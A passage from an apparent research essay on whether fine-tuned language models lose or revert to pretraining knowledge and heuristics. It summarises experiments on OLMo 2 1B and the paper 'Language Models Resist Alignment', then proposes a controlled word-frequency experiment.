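The model recovered without this correction because normalisation rescales its internal state to a fixed size, so a large common shift leaves less room for information about individual people. This helps at first because the model's specific guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift interferes with them. Training then reduces the shift, which also makes the facts about A accessible again.

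The same kind of collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, when the researchers fine-tuned it on new facts. They then took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and removed the single direction that accounted for most of it. This restored most of the lost facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the individual facts were suppressed, but it does not show that a model also keeps the simple rules it stopped using during pretraining.

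In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly that fine-tuned models tend to revert to their pretraining behaviour. They treat a model as a compressor of its training data. Further training should then damage the model's fit to the fine-tuning data much more than its fit to the pretraining data, because the pretraining dataset is so much larger.

In one test, researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on the outputs of the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's outputs always gave a lower loss than the reverse. For one Llama 2 model, for example, the losses were 0.159 and 0.202. But the earlier checkpoint's outputs may simply have been easier to predict.

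They also fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, followed by up to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews lost their positive tone faster, and the decline then levelled off. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, negative reviews teach a model to write negatively, so the models could have been learning a new tone as well as returning to their pretrained behaviour. Fine-tuning on neutral text, and measuring whether the outputs approached those of the original pretrained model, would separate the two effects.

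### Changing the base rates during training

The three explanations are hard to separate in existing models because early and late training data usually have similar statistics. If "the" is the most common word throughout training, a model that falls back on "the" could be using a heuristic it learned early or the base rate in its current data.

An experiment could test whether an uncertain model falls back on the word frequencies from early training or on those from training as a whole. Suppose two invented words, "blick" and "dax", appear in the same kinds of sentence. "Blick" makes up 90% of their occurrences in the first tenth of training and 10% after that, so "dax" makes up 82% overall. Researchers would first check that early checkpoints favoured "blick", then give the final model prompts that contain no clue to which word comes next. They would also look for the components that encode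 the two words' frequencies and ablate those components on prompts where the context determines the answer.

| Explanation | Word favoured without a clue | Effect of the ablation when the context is clear |
|---|---|---|
| A stored early heuristic returns | blick | Little or none |
| The model uses base rates only when it needs them | dax | Little or none |
| The model never abandoned the frequency heuristic | dax, if training kept updating it | The two words' scores shift |

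If the final model favoured "blick", the researchers would still have to show that the same components had produced that preference early in training. If it favoured "dax" and the scores shifted, they could use prompts with weak clues to check whether frequency had too much influence. A model that combined frequency and context well would choose "dax" about as often as it was correct, while a leftover bias would make it choose "dax" too often.
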